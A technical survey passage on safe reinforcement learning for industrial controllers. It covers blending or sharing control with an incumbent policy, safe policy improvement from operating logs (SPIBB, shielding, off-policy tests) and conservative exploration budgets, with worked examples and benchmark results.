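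If the learner's corrections aren't capped or checked, the combined controller can be unsafe even when the incumbent is safe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) added unrestricted corrections to a model predictive controller that never failed on its own. In four simulated tasks, the combination failed in an average of 3.6 to 7.8 of the first 100 training episodes. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the usual learning objective does not include stability or constraints, and a learner penalized for violating constraints can still violate them while it learns.

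### Blending the two policies

A blended controller carries out a weighted average of two commands:

a = λ·a_b + (1 − λ)·a_θ,

where a_b is the incumbent's command, a_θ is the learner's, and λ is the incumbent's share. The incumbent's evidence fully applies only when λ = 1. As with two controllers steering around opposite sides of an obstacle, an average of two safe commands can be unsafe.

A fixed share limits the learner's influence, as a cap does. In the valve example, an incumbent with an 80% share contributes 48 percentage points. Even if the learner commands a fully open valve, it adds only 20, so the valve reaches 68% and the loss is 144.

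In RL-AR, a method by Tian and colleagues, the safe controller's share of the command, λ, varies with the state. It starts close to 1 everywhere, and the algorithm then adjusts it to the value expected to yield the most reward. In states the system seldom visits, λ changes little, so the safe controller stays dominant. Tian and colleagues prove that the blend's long-run reward differs from the safe controller's by at most a constant times (1 − λ) times the difference between the two commands. This limits lost reward but doesn't rule out safety violations. They also prove that if the learner finds a unique best policy, the best value of λ is zero, so the blend need not reduce reward in the end.

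The four tasks were two versions of blood-sugar control, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. The safe controller planned with a deliberately inaccurate model of each system. In five runs per task, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes, while an unprotected learner failed in 19 to 99 of them on average, depending on the task. RL-AR's final reward was higher than the safe controller's and matched or beat the unprotected learner's. In two of the tasks, its reward sometimes fell below the safe controller's early in training.

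With 500 episodes per task and no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.6% per episode. The result also depends on the safe controller's model. In the simpler blood-sugar task, the safe controller itself caused failures when two of the patient's true parameters were at most 37.5% of the values in the model.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tie the share to safety instead of reward. Their method, AutoSafe, gives each state a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The incumbent's share is

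λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1),

so it rises from 0 to 1 as the margin disappears. The learner also adjusts p, which controls how late the rise comes. Halfway to the boundary, the incumbent's share is 38% if p = 1 and 8% if p = 5. A larger share also reduces the random variation in the learner's actions, so the system explores less when it is close to danger.

If the monitor detects an imminent violation, the incumbent takes over completely, as in the Simplex architecture. AutoSafe's guarantee therefore depends on the same evidence as an ordinary fallback's. The gradual part is meant to make learning easier, since a sudden replacement gives the learner little information about how to improve its proposed action.

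Cao and colleagues compared several methods in four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table gives average reward, with the average number of violations in brackets.

| Task | Reward-driven blend | Added correction | Hard switch | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 474 (40) | 478 (16) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Blood sugar | −384 (0) | −503 (48) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Four-rotor drone | 89 (47,150) | 0.4 (1,259) | 18 (50) | 741 (0) |
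| Four-legged robot | 477 (961) | 1,494 (523) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

The reward-driven blend uses the same idea as RL-AR, which had no failures in Tian and colleagues' tests. On the cart and pole, the blend averaged 39.8 violations, with a standard deviation of 89.0. One run with 199 violations and four with none would produce exactly these figures, so a method can be safe in most runs and still fail badly in one. Cao and colleagues attribute the violations to a share chosen only for reward. However, they ran the blend themselves, apparently with a different safe controller, so their test does not directly repeat the earlier one.

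AutoSafe clearly outperformed a hard switch only on the drone. Its advantage was less clear on the cart and pole. On the four-legged robot, rewards varied far more between runs than between the two methods, and on the blood sugar task the hard switch did slightly better.

Gradual blending helped in a further test, where the safe controller held the cart at the center of its track but the learner had to move it 0.1 or 0.2 m away. With a hard switch, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and the learner made little further progress. With AutoSafe, the safe controller's share kept falling. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole in three runs, and it improved while staying safe.

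In *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020) blend the incumbent's command with the learner's, giving more weight to the more confident one. They train five copies of the learner in simulation and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. If the variance is 0.2 for the incumbent's command and 0.05 for the learners' commands, the learners get 80% of the weight. If the learners' variance rises to 0.8, their weight falls to 20%.

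On two routes through a real office, the learner alone collided on both. The incumbent took 271 and 148 seconds, and the blend took 184 and 131. A well-tuned conventional planner took 154 and 153 seconds, so better engineering alone might have achieved much of the gain. The blend can stall when the two controllers assign high confidence to very different actions, and Rana and colleagues suggest always using the incumbent then.

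### Sharing control over time

The two policies can also take turns. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) applies this to mobile-phone antennas. Tilting an antenna further down strengthens the signal nearby but can leave distant users without coverage. An existing safe policy makes each decision with probability k, which starts near 1, and the learner makes the rest. After every two episodes, k falls by 0.1 if their average reward was at least as high as that of the previous two.

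In six runs of a simulated network with seven base stations and 21 cells, unrestricted learners at first performed much worse than the existing rules. The scheme followed the rules at first and later earned more reward. "Safe" here means performing at least as well as the rules, so the result provides no evidence about whether the scheme would respect any separate safety limit.

The handover rule can also give the learner full control when reward isn't improving. If reward only fluctuated, about half of the comparisons would still pass, and the learner would gain full control after about 40 episodes, compared with 20 if every comparison passed. The rule never raises k once it has fallen.

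Dey and colleagues' joint imitation and reinforcement learning method, JIRL, lets the learner act when it is fairly certain and its action is close to the incumbent's. The test covers several recent steps because, in driving, small differences can add up until the car leaves the road. When the incumbent acts, JIRL also trains the learner on an invented record in which the learner's own proposal led to the same next state but earned less reward. This pushes the learner toward imitation, but it can depart further from the incumbent as it becomes more certain.

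A small physical car cut its lap time from 13.5 to 9.4 seconds after 45 minutes of training. In simulation, Dey and colleagues compared JIRL with learners that first imitated the incumbent and then improved by standard methods. JIRL's total shortfall against the incumbent was 2,863 in a landing task, compared with 60,744 for the other approach, and 16,814 in a walking task, compared with 33,039. In the walking task, 99% of JIRL's shortfall came after the learner had full control, so a completed handover doesn't mean the learner has become reliable. JIRL does not bound the shortfall.

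Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, leave the incumbent in charge of every state where it does better than the learner. They call this *shadow mode*, though the learner sometimes acts. At each step, the program estimates the future reward of both proposed actions and carries out the one with the higher estimate. In another version, the learner chooses which of the two controls the system.

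The simulated agent had to reach a goal on the other side of a square. The incumbent moved straight toward the goal and got stuck behind any obstacle in its path. In five runs of each version, the combined policy learned to go around obstacles, while the incumbent still controlled more than 90% of the steps. A learner trained without the incumbent did not learn the task.

In the version where the learner decided who acted, it tended to leave everything to the incumbent if it earned reward only at the goal. The fix was to penalize proposals that differed from the incumbent's. In the version where estimated reward determined who acted, the learner acted more often early in training because its estimates were still random. This was harmless in a simulation where a collision only made the agent stay put, but on real equipment it would give the learner more control when it had learned the least.

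An incumbent that breaks constraints is a poor policy to stay close to. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) limits the learner's distance from the incumbent but increases the limit when reward falls or violations rise. Each update first improves reward, then moves the policy back within the distance limit, and finally adjusts it to meet the constraints. Across five tasks, the method averaged 40% more reward than competing methods, with a tenth of the violations.

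### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Guarantee kept | Reward reachable | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing setpoints | The loops' evidence, within the setpoints and rates of change it covers | Gains from better targets, but not from faster loops | Plant responses to different setpoints across weather and load | Setpoints that move too often or are unsafe together |
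| Tuning gains | The original proof only for gains it covers, including changes between them | Gains from better tracking of the same targets | Loop responses in each operating condition | Oscillation, or too little cooling at peak load |
| Adding a bounded correction | The original limit, if the cap fits within the proof's slack | Whatever lies within the cap (75% of the gap in the valve example) | Results of small changes around the incumbent's commands | A correction stuck at its cap, or an unstable loop |
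| Blending or sharing control | Full evidence only while the incumbent has complete control, or with a verified hard switch | Up to the best safe policy if the incumbent's share can fall to zero | Enough visits to each state to compare the policies | The learner gains control too early or leaves everything to the incumbent |

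## Learning from the incumbent's operating records

A learner that chooses setpoints, tunes gains or adds corrections needs data on what its changes would do. The incumbent's operating records are the easiest data to get because they already exist. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a learner trains on a fixed set of records and controls nothing until engineers deploy the finished policy. This means it can't damage the equipment during training, but it also can't test its conclusions there.

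### What "safe" means in safe policy improvement

*Safe policy improvement* means producing, from records alone, a policy that performs no worse than the incumbent with a stated probability. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, gives gas and wind turbines as possible applications. A company that installs a policy it has never seen running takes a risk, so it wants a limit on the chance that the new policy is much worse than the old one. The usual requirement is

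Pr(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_b is the incumbent, π is the new policy and ρ is expected long-run reward. The slack ζ is the loss that engineers are willing to tolerate, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger loss.

"Safe" here refers only to reward. If the reward counts only electricity, a policy that saves power by starving a pump can count as safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee assumes the incumbent is safe and sets no limit on how dangerous the new policy can be. Physical safety follows only if engineers also model the constraints. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation isn't enough, because the learner can then accept violations to save more energy. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) recommends measuring safety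 separately from reward.

### Why rarely tried actions mislead a learner

Suppose the records show a plant in the same state 200 times. The incumbent set a valve to 40% open on 180 of these occasions, to 50% on 18 and to 60% on two. Energy use afterwards averaged 100 units at the 40% setting, 94 at 50% and 80 at 60%.

An ordinary offline learner estimates the plant's responses from these averages and chooses the policy that looks best, so it would always use 60%. But the 60% average comes from only two results. If single results vary with a standard deviation of 15 units, the average of two has a standard error of about 11 units, compared with 3.5 for the average of 18. If the 60% setting really used 10 units more than the 50% setting, it would still look better by chance about 19% of the time. In a plant with 50 such states, the learner would choose the worse setting in about nine of them.

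### How SPIBB works

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by copying the incumbent wherever the records are thin. Their method, SPIBB, has five steps:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Mark every action with fewer than N records in that state, where N is a threshold that engineers choose.
3. Estimate the plant's responses and rewards from the records.
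4. In each state, give every marked action the same probability as the incumbent did. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated long-run reward.
5. Recalculate the long-run rewards under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

With a threshold of 10, the valve example works out as follows.

| Valve setting | Times used | Incumbent | Ordinary offline learner | SPIBB |
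|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 18 | 9% | 0% | 99% |
| 60% | 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The 60% setting keeps its 1% probability no matter how good its two results look. The other 99% goes to the 50% setting, the better of the remaining two.

This caution can reduce reward. Suppose the three settings actually use 100, 94 and 90 units. The incumbent then averages 99.4 units, SPIBB averages 94.0, and a policy that always used the 60% setting would average 90. SPIBB closes 58% of the gap between the incumbent and that policy. The 60% setting would become eligible after eight more uses, but at 1% of visits, those would take about 800 more visits to that state.

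SPIBB also keeps the incumbent's 1% probability of taking an action if the only two recorded results look terrible. Laroche and colleagues tried a variant that can lower the probability of a marked action (one with too few records) but can't raise it. They have not proved that this variant improves on the incumbent, although it was usually both safer and better in their experiments.

For the original method, they prove that the requirement holds with

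ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S / δ)) − predicted improvement,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and Vmax the largest possible long-run reward. The predicted improvement is how much better the new policy looks than the incumbent in the model estimated from the records. A higher threshold reduces the slack but leaves the learner fewer actions to change.

With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this formula requires a threshold of about 33 million to reduce its first term to a tenth of Vmax. A controller that makes 288 decisions a day would need 312 years to record one action that often, even if it took no other action. With a threshold of 20, the first term is 128 times Vmax, although no policy can lose more than twice Vmax. The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20, so the support for these values comes from the experiments rather than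 the proof. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives a tighter bound.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with an allowance for change in each state. Changing an action's probability uses up the allowance in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears. In the valve example, a change at the 60% setting would use about 9.5 times as much as an equal change at 40%.

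The paper claimed a safety proof for this method, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* that the proof wrongly assumes uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next. If an action leads with equal probability to two states, each gets about half of the records, and uncertainty rises by a factor of at least √2 on average, which violates the assumption for any γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the incumbent when judged by the average recorded return of each action.

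### Testing a candidate policy on old records

Engineers can also train a candidate policy by any method and then test it on the records. A *high-confidence off-policy test* reweights the incumbent's recorded runs to estimate how the candidate would have performed. For each step of a run, it divides the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the incumbent's, then multiplies these ratios to get the run's weight. Engineers use the weighted rewards to calculate a lower confidence limit on the candidate's reward, and they keep the incumbent unless this limit exceeds the incumbent's own reward.

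The test needs no model of the plant, but the weights quickly become extreme. SPIBB's policy in the valve example uses the 50% setting 11 times as often as the incumbent did. A run with ten such steps would get a weight of 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, so a few runs could determine the whole estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the run. The test is therefore much better suited to short sequences of decisions than to a plant that requires hundreds of decisions a day.

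*SNPL* (2025) extends such tests to several measures at once. It considers only candidates that pass on every *guardrail* (a measure that engineers want to protect) and chooses the one with the highest estimated value on the main goal. If no candidate passes, it returns the incumbent. A guardrail could be the number of minutes per day that the water is too warm, which would include a physical limit in the test, but only as an average. The method also corrects for choosing among many candidates with the same data. Without that correction, about five out of 100 candidates that were no better than the incumbent would pass if each had a 5% chance of passing by luck.

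### Penalizing uncertainty

A learner can also penalize uncertain actions instead of fixing their probabilities. One simple method subtracts κ/√n from an action's estimated reward, where n is the number of records of that action and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the valve example, this adds κ/√n to the estimated energy use. With κ = 20, the learner still chooses the 60% setting, because that setting's two lucky results outweigh the penalty. With κ = 30 it narrowly chooses 50%, and with κ = 40 it chooses the incumbent's usual 40%.

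Laroche and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulation where an agent had to cross a 25-square grid. A penalty strength of 0.003 worked very well. At 0.002 the agent behaved much like an ordinary learner, and at 0.004 it stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

### What the benchmarks show

Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with new records each time. Ordinary offline learning beat the incumbent on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large sets of records, because the incumbent had tried some actions only once or twice. SPIBB's average reward in the worst 1% of repetitions stayed at or above the incumbent's level, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs.

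Another test used randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the incumbent was only a little better than random, ordinary learning and penalties did best, and SPIBB was too cautious when it had few records. When the incumbent was already close to optimal, every method except SPIBB was unsafe in the worst 1% of runs. A well-tuned industrial controller is more like the near-optimal incumbent, so SPIBB's caution is probably worth the reward it gives up there.

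In a simulated helicopter task, a neural network replaced the table of states, and SPIBB estimated its counts from how similar the recorded states were. An ordinary deep learner trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did much worse than the incumbent. SPIBB improved average reward with any threshold of at least 1, and also improved the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8.

Scholl and colleagues compared more methods on random problems and on Wet Chicken, a task in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. In 10,000 trials of each, the highest average reward came from a method that penalized uncertainty, while methods that restricted changes to the policy generally did better in the worst 1% of trials. One exception was DUIPI, a penalty method that did best in the worst 1% of trials on the random problems once it had more than about 100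 recorded runs, but had one of the lowest averages on Wet Chicken.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for each method that performed best on the task itself. An operator with only a log can't run thousands of trials to find the right threshold or penalty.

### When the log shows only one action

*Coverage* is how well recorded data represent the states a new policy would visit and the actions it would take. A deterministic incumbent always takes the same action in the same state, so its records contain no examples of alternative actions in that state.

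Suppose the incumbent always opens the valve to 40% in a certain state. At one plant, 50% would save energy, and at another it would overheat the building. Both plants could produce the same log, so any method that used only the log would have to recommend the same policy for both, and couldn't guarantee an improvement at the first without risking a loss at the second. More years of the same log wouldn't help. SPIBB would return the incumbent's policy, and an off-policy test of 50% would have to divide by the incumbent's probability of choosing it, which is zero.

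This is also why a chiller model that Luo and colleagues trained on repetitive logs often ignored the commands it received. If commands follow directly from the weather and load, a model can predict the plant's behavior from the weather and load alone.

Some variation in the operating log is misleading. Suppose an operator opens the valve to 60% only when a pump sounds rough, and nobody records the noise. The log will then show high energy use at 60%, although the worn pump caused it.

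The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. In Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues wrote a sensible rule for steering the boat and made it take random actions 10% of the time, because otherwise the data would have covered at most one action per state. In three of Galesloot and colleagues' four tasks, the incumbent acted at random half the time. Few plant owners would accept either rate, so these results are weak evidence of how much a learner could gain from an ordinary plant log.

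### Getting evidence about other actions

The most direct remedy is to add small planned variations to the incumbent's commands. If results have a standard deviation of 15 units, it takes about 50 uses of each of two settings before a true difference of 6 units is twice its standard error. If the incumbent used 50% instead of 40% on a random 5% of visits, collecting 50 uses of the new setting would take about 1,000 visits. If the new setting were 6 units worse, the experiment would lower the average result by 0.3 units per visit. The variations need their own safety checks, and small ones reveal little about settings further away. They are also a form of exploration during operation, so they need limits on lost reward.

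Engineers can instead use physical knowledge to fill gaps in the log. Simão's methods rely on each quantity in a system depending directly on only a few others, as may be the case. With ten quantities at ten levels each, a complete table has ten billion states. If each quantity depends on only three others, ten tables of 1,000 entries are enough for each action. Simão found that this structure can reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude and let a learner apply evidence from one state to another. However, the assumed structure may be wrong. For example, a model that omits the effect of scale buildup on a heat exchanger may predict, with high confidence, the same saving for a clean plant and a clogged one.

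A neural network can learn the model too. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the real improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts minus a term for modelling error. One condition is that each new policy stays close to the one before it. But a log with only one action per state gives no measure of the model's error for other actions.

Records from several sites cover a wider range of settings, because their engineers will have chosen different ones. But if a plant with a valve setting of 50% consumes less energy than one with a setting of 40%, the reason may be newer chillers rather than the valve setting. Comparing each plant with itself before and after a retuning removes such fixed differences, although the weather and the equipment's condition may still have changed. SPIBB's proof also doesn't cover pooled records, because it assumes that the incumbent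 being improved produced all of the data.

Sometimes the incumbent's rule isn't written down, for instance because people ran the plant by hand. Simão shows that safe policy improvement can still give guarantees using an estimate of the rule from the records. The estimate supplies the missing action probabilities but adds no evidence about untried actions.

### Adding physical safety to the records

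Even a learner that only imitates an accident-free log can end up with an unsafe policy. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to records that contain no unsafe states and notes that the policy may still be unsafe when it runs, because it can assign some probability to behavior that isn't in the data.

Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. Engineers specify which states are unsafe, which target states the system should reach, and which transitions are possible. The method estimates a range for the probability of each transition and assumes the worst values in those ranges. It removes an action if the worst-case probability of failing to reach a target state safely is too high, even with the best choices afterwards. If the incumbent used a removed action, the method spreads that action's probability over the permitted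 ones.

The ranges are wide unless there are many records. With 800 possible transitions and 90% overall confidence, ten records of an action give a margin of about 70 percentage points either side of the estimate. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 48,000 records. Galesloot and colleagues note that tighter formulas may exist. In three of their four tasks, they allowed a 20% probability of failure, which would be far too high for most plants.

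If no action meets the limit, the method allows those that come closest, so the guarantee can fail where there are the fewest records. The limit also applies to each state separately, so the total risk over a run can exceed it, as in Könighofer and colleagues' four-step example.

In 1,000 repetitions of each task, shielding generally improved both the average reward and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The effect was largest in a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. With little data, the shielded learners avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more data, they matched the unshielded learners, so the shield didn't prevent near-optimal performance in these tasks. But all four tasks gave negative reward for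 unsafe states, so avoiding danger also raised the score. In a plant where the dangerous action saves energy, a shield would be more likely to reduce reward.

### The 2025 chemical-process study

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated chemical reactor to show how much a learner can gain from varied records. The reactor is a tank in which a heat-producing reaction makes a polymer. The controller sets the coolant temperature and the flow of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. If the tank reaches around 365 K, the reaction can run away.

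The study covered a startup and two changes of product grade, one to a lower polymer concentration and one to a higher. For each, Durkin and colleagues ran 100 proportional-integral controllers for 100 simulated hours. They drew the gains at random from a tenfold range. The most cautious controllers didn't reach the target in time, while the most aggressive could cause a runaway during startup or the change to a lower concentration.

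One learner imitated the recorded actions without using their rewards. Another used *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. IQL estimates the value of each state from the better recorded actions there, by penalizing underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than this value. Durkin and colleagues also tested each learner with a correction that adjusts its commands to reduce a predicted error.

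In the table, 0 is the worst recorded run in each scenario and 100 is the best.

| Scenario | Recorded controllers | Imitation | Imitation with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Lower concentration | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Higher concentration | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

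Imitation scored only 4.7 in the change to a higher concentration because slow controllers dominated the records and it copied them. IQL could favor the better actions from different runs, and its average score was more than twice that of the recorded controllers. The correction greatly helped imitation but hardly changed IQL's average, although it raised IQL's lowest startup score from 72.7 to 81.1.

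Beating the average recorded controller is an easy standard, though. Engineers could use the same records to find the best run in each scenario and install its gains. That run scored 100 by definition, and although some of its success may have been luck, its gains would probably do well again. The study didn't test this alternative, so it doesn't show that the improvement required a learner.

Neither IQL nor the correction has a stated probability of matching the incumbent. The correction reduces errors in concentration and temperature but doesn't enforce a limit on runaways. Even if a learner had no runaways in 100 test runs, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3% on the probability of a runaway per run, which is far too high for a real reactor.

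The records were also unusually informative because they came from 100 differently tuned controllers. A real plant may have run with one set of gains for years. Measurement noise and disturbances would still vary its commands a little, but its log would contain much less evidence about faster or slower control.

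## Exploring on the live system without falling below the incumbent

A learner can't find out what other actions would do from the records of a controller that always acts the same way, so it eventually has to try them on the working plant. While it does, the owner may want the total reward to stay close to what the incumbent would have earned, and the expected safety cost to stay within its limit. Earning more reward makes the learner less likely to violate the reward requirement, but may bring it closer to the safety limit.

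Most of the theory divides operation into *episodes*, complete runs such as one day at a plant. The learner chooses a policy before each episode and keeps it until the end.

### Saving up a budget for trials

*Conservative exploration* is learning under a floor on reward. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, require that after every episode t

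V(π₁) + … + V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · V(π_b),

where V(π) is the expected reward of policy π in one episode, π_b is the incumbent, and α is the share of the incumbent's reward that the owner is willing to risk. They assume that V(π_b) is known, because an incumbent has usually run long enough for engineers to estimate it.

Suppose the incumbent earns 1 a day and α is 0.1. The floor rises by 0.9 a day, so each day under the incumbent adds 0.1 to a budget for trials. A trial day that may earn 0 uses 0.9 of that budget, so the incumbent must run for nine days first. After ten days, the total is then at least 9, which is the floor. If engineers can show that the trial day will earn at least 0.5, it uses at most 0.4 and needs only four incumbent days. A trial certain to earn at least 0.9 needs none. In general, a trial certain to earn at least m, where m is no more than 1 − α, needs (1 − α − m)/α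 incumbent days. With α = 0.01, a trial that may earn nothing needs 99.

Each day spent running the incumbent gives up the difference between its reward and that of the best safe policy. If the incumbent earns 1.0 a day and the best safe policy earns 1.2, waiting nine days gives up 1.8 in reward and waiting four gives up 0.8. A fallback that cuts a poor trial short can therefore raise reward as well as safety, because the owner can count on more reward from each trial and so needs to wait fewer days before it. Any day on which the learner earns more than 0.9 also adds to the budget.

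The requirement applies to expected reward. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm could guarantee the same for actual reward, because even the best policy can have bad luck. A plant could meet the requirement and still have a hot month in which its metered reward falls below the floor.

### What the budget costs in the long run

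Let κ = α · V(π_b) be the loss the owner tolerates per episode, and let Δ be the incumbent's shortfall, which is the reward gap per episode. Many ordinary learning algorithms have a regret of at most about C√t after t episodes, where C depends on the size of the problem. Over the same t episodes, the best policy would beat the floor by (κ + Δ)t. The learner's total can therefore fall below the floor by at most

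C√t − (κ + Δ)t.

This shortfall grows at first and then shrinks, because the learner improves. Its largest value is C²/(4(κ + Δ)), which is all the budget the learner ever needs. Each incumbent episode saves κ, so the incumbent has to run for C²/(4κ(κ + Δ)) episodes. Each of these loses Δ, so the extra regret is

(C²/4) · Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)).

Yang and colleagues' simpler algorithm follows this calculation. It runs the incumbent until it has saved enough reward, then switches permanently to an ordinary learner. An earlier algorithm saved enough to cover trials for the whole planned period, which Yang and colleagues show is unnecessary.

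Suppose C = 2 and κ = 0.1. If Δ = 0.1, the learner needs a budget of 5, which takes 50 days of running the incumbent and forgoes 5 in reward. If Δ = 0.9, a budget of 1 is enough and takes only ten days, but forgoes 0.9 per day, or 9 in total. A larger reward gap shortens the wait because a good policy soon earns well above the floor. However large the gap, the total reward forgone cannot exceed 1/κ, which is 10 here.

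The extra regret from the budget doesn't depend on the number of episodes. It stays at 5 or 9, while the bound on the learner's ordinary regret, 2√T after T episodes, reaches 100 after 2,500 daily episodes. Halving the owner's tolerance κ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the extra regret from 5 to 13.3 when Δ = 0.1, and from 9 to 18.9 when Δ = 0.9.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a better algorithm couldn't avoid this cost. Suppose every unconstrained learner has a regret of at least ξ√T on some problem of a given type. Then every learner that respects the floor has, on some problem of that type, a regret of at least the order of

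max{ ξ√T, ξ²Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)) }.

The proof has two cases, depending on how often an algorithm runs the incumbent. If it does so at least ξ²/(κ(κ + Δ)) times, it loses Δ each time, which gives the second term. If it does so less often, then on a hard problem its other episodes lose so much that it needs a budget of order ξ²/(κ + Δ). Building up that budget would take about as many incumbent episodes as in the first case, so the algorithm cannot avoid the loss in the second term.

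For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ξ² is H³SA, and Yang and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The lower bound describes the hardest problems of each type, so exploring on a particular plant may sacrifice much less reward.

The simpler algorithm requires the value of Δ, which engineers rarely know. A second version calculates a lower confidence limit on the reward of every policy it has tried and of the next candidate. It runs the candidate only if these limits, together with the budget already saved, keep the total above the floor. Its regret bound has the same form as the simpler algorithm's. In the example, once the lower limit for a trial policy reached 0.5 a day, the wait before the next trial would fall from nine days to four.

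### When a trial affects the next day

The budget calculation assumes that every episode starts from the same state. On a real plant, a bad trial may leave the building warm, and the incumbent has to use extra energy to cool it. If the incumbent earns only 0.7 on the day after a trial that earned 0, the two days together fall 1.1 below the floor, so the incumbent has to run for 11 days before the trial instead of nine.

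Garcelon and colleagues study this problem in systems that run continuously. Running the incumbent may not add to the budget immediately, because the learner may have left the system in a state that the incumbent would not have reached. Their algorithm therefore allows pessimistically for these after-effects when checking whether the budget is large enough to try a new policy.

The total regret is still of order √T, but the bound on the time spent running the incumbent can also grow as √T instead of levelling off. This bound depends on the longest expected time any policy could take to get from one state to another. That time must be finite, so the result doesn't cover systems that can be permanently damaged. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid these conditions.

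The test used a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The incumbent earned an average of 0.565 per step, about 6% less than the best policy's 0.603. Over 100 runs, the conservative algorithm met the requirement at every level of α tested, while an ordinary learner often broke it early on. At first the conservative algorithm lost reward at the same rate as the incumbent, and it caught up with the ordinary learner sooner when α was larger. Each run had 70,000 steps, which would take more than 5,800 years in a real warehouse because each step is a monthly order.

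### A floor for every episode

An owner might not accept one terrible day in exchange for nine ordinary ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires every episode's expected reward to be at least V(π_b) − κ. Extra reward in one episode cannot make up for a shortfall in another. In the example, the learner could not schedule a full trial day that might earn 0, however many days it ran the incumbent.

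The learner can still take a small risk each day. One of their algorithms, EpsMix, chooses at random before each episode whether to run the learner's policy or the incumbent's. If the incumbent earns 1 and a trial may earn 0, a 10% chance of a trial gives an expected reward of at least 0.9. Trials happen about as often as when the owner saves up for them. The guarantee covers only the expected reward before the draw, so an unlucky draw can still produce a day that earns 0.

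The other algorithm, StepMix, lets the incumbent run the first part of the episode and the learner the rest. It calculates the lowest plausible reward for each possible handover time and chooses the earliest time that meets the floor. Suppose the lowest plausible reward is 0.94 if the incumbent runs the first 20 hours of the day, and 0.86 if it runs only the first 19. The learner can then control the last four hours, and because the floor of 0.9 is halfway between the two rewards, the algorithm picks either controller for hour 20 with equal probability. As data accumulate, the lowest plausible rewards rise and the handover can come earlier.

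For both algorithms, the main part of the regret bound has the same form as for unconstrained learning. The extra regret depends mainly on Δ/κ² instead of Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)). With κ = 0.1, the two factors are as follows.

| Incumbent's shortfall Δ | Floor on the running total | Floor on every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

The per-episode factor is unbounded because the learner can't use the reward from good episodes to offset losses in later trials. Li and colleagues describe their extra loss of reward as matching Yang and colleagues' lower bound up to a constant. The ratio between the two doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but it is tenfold in the last row. Yang and colleagues proved the lower bound for the weaker requirement, so it doesn't settle whether guaranteeing a per-episode floor requires giving up this much more reward.

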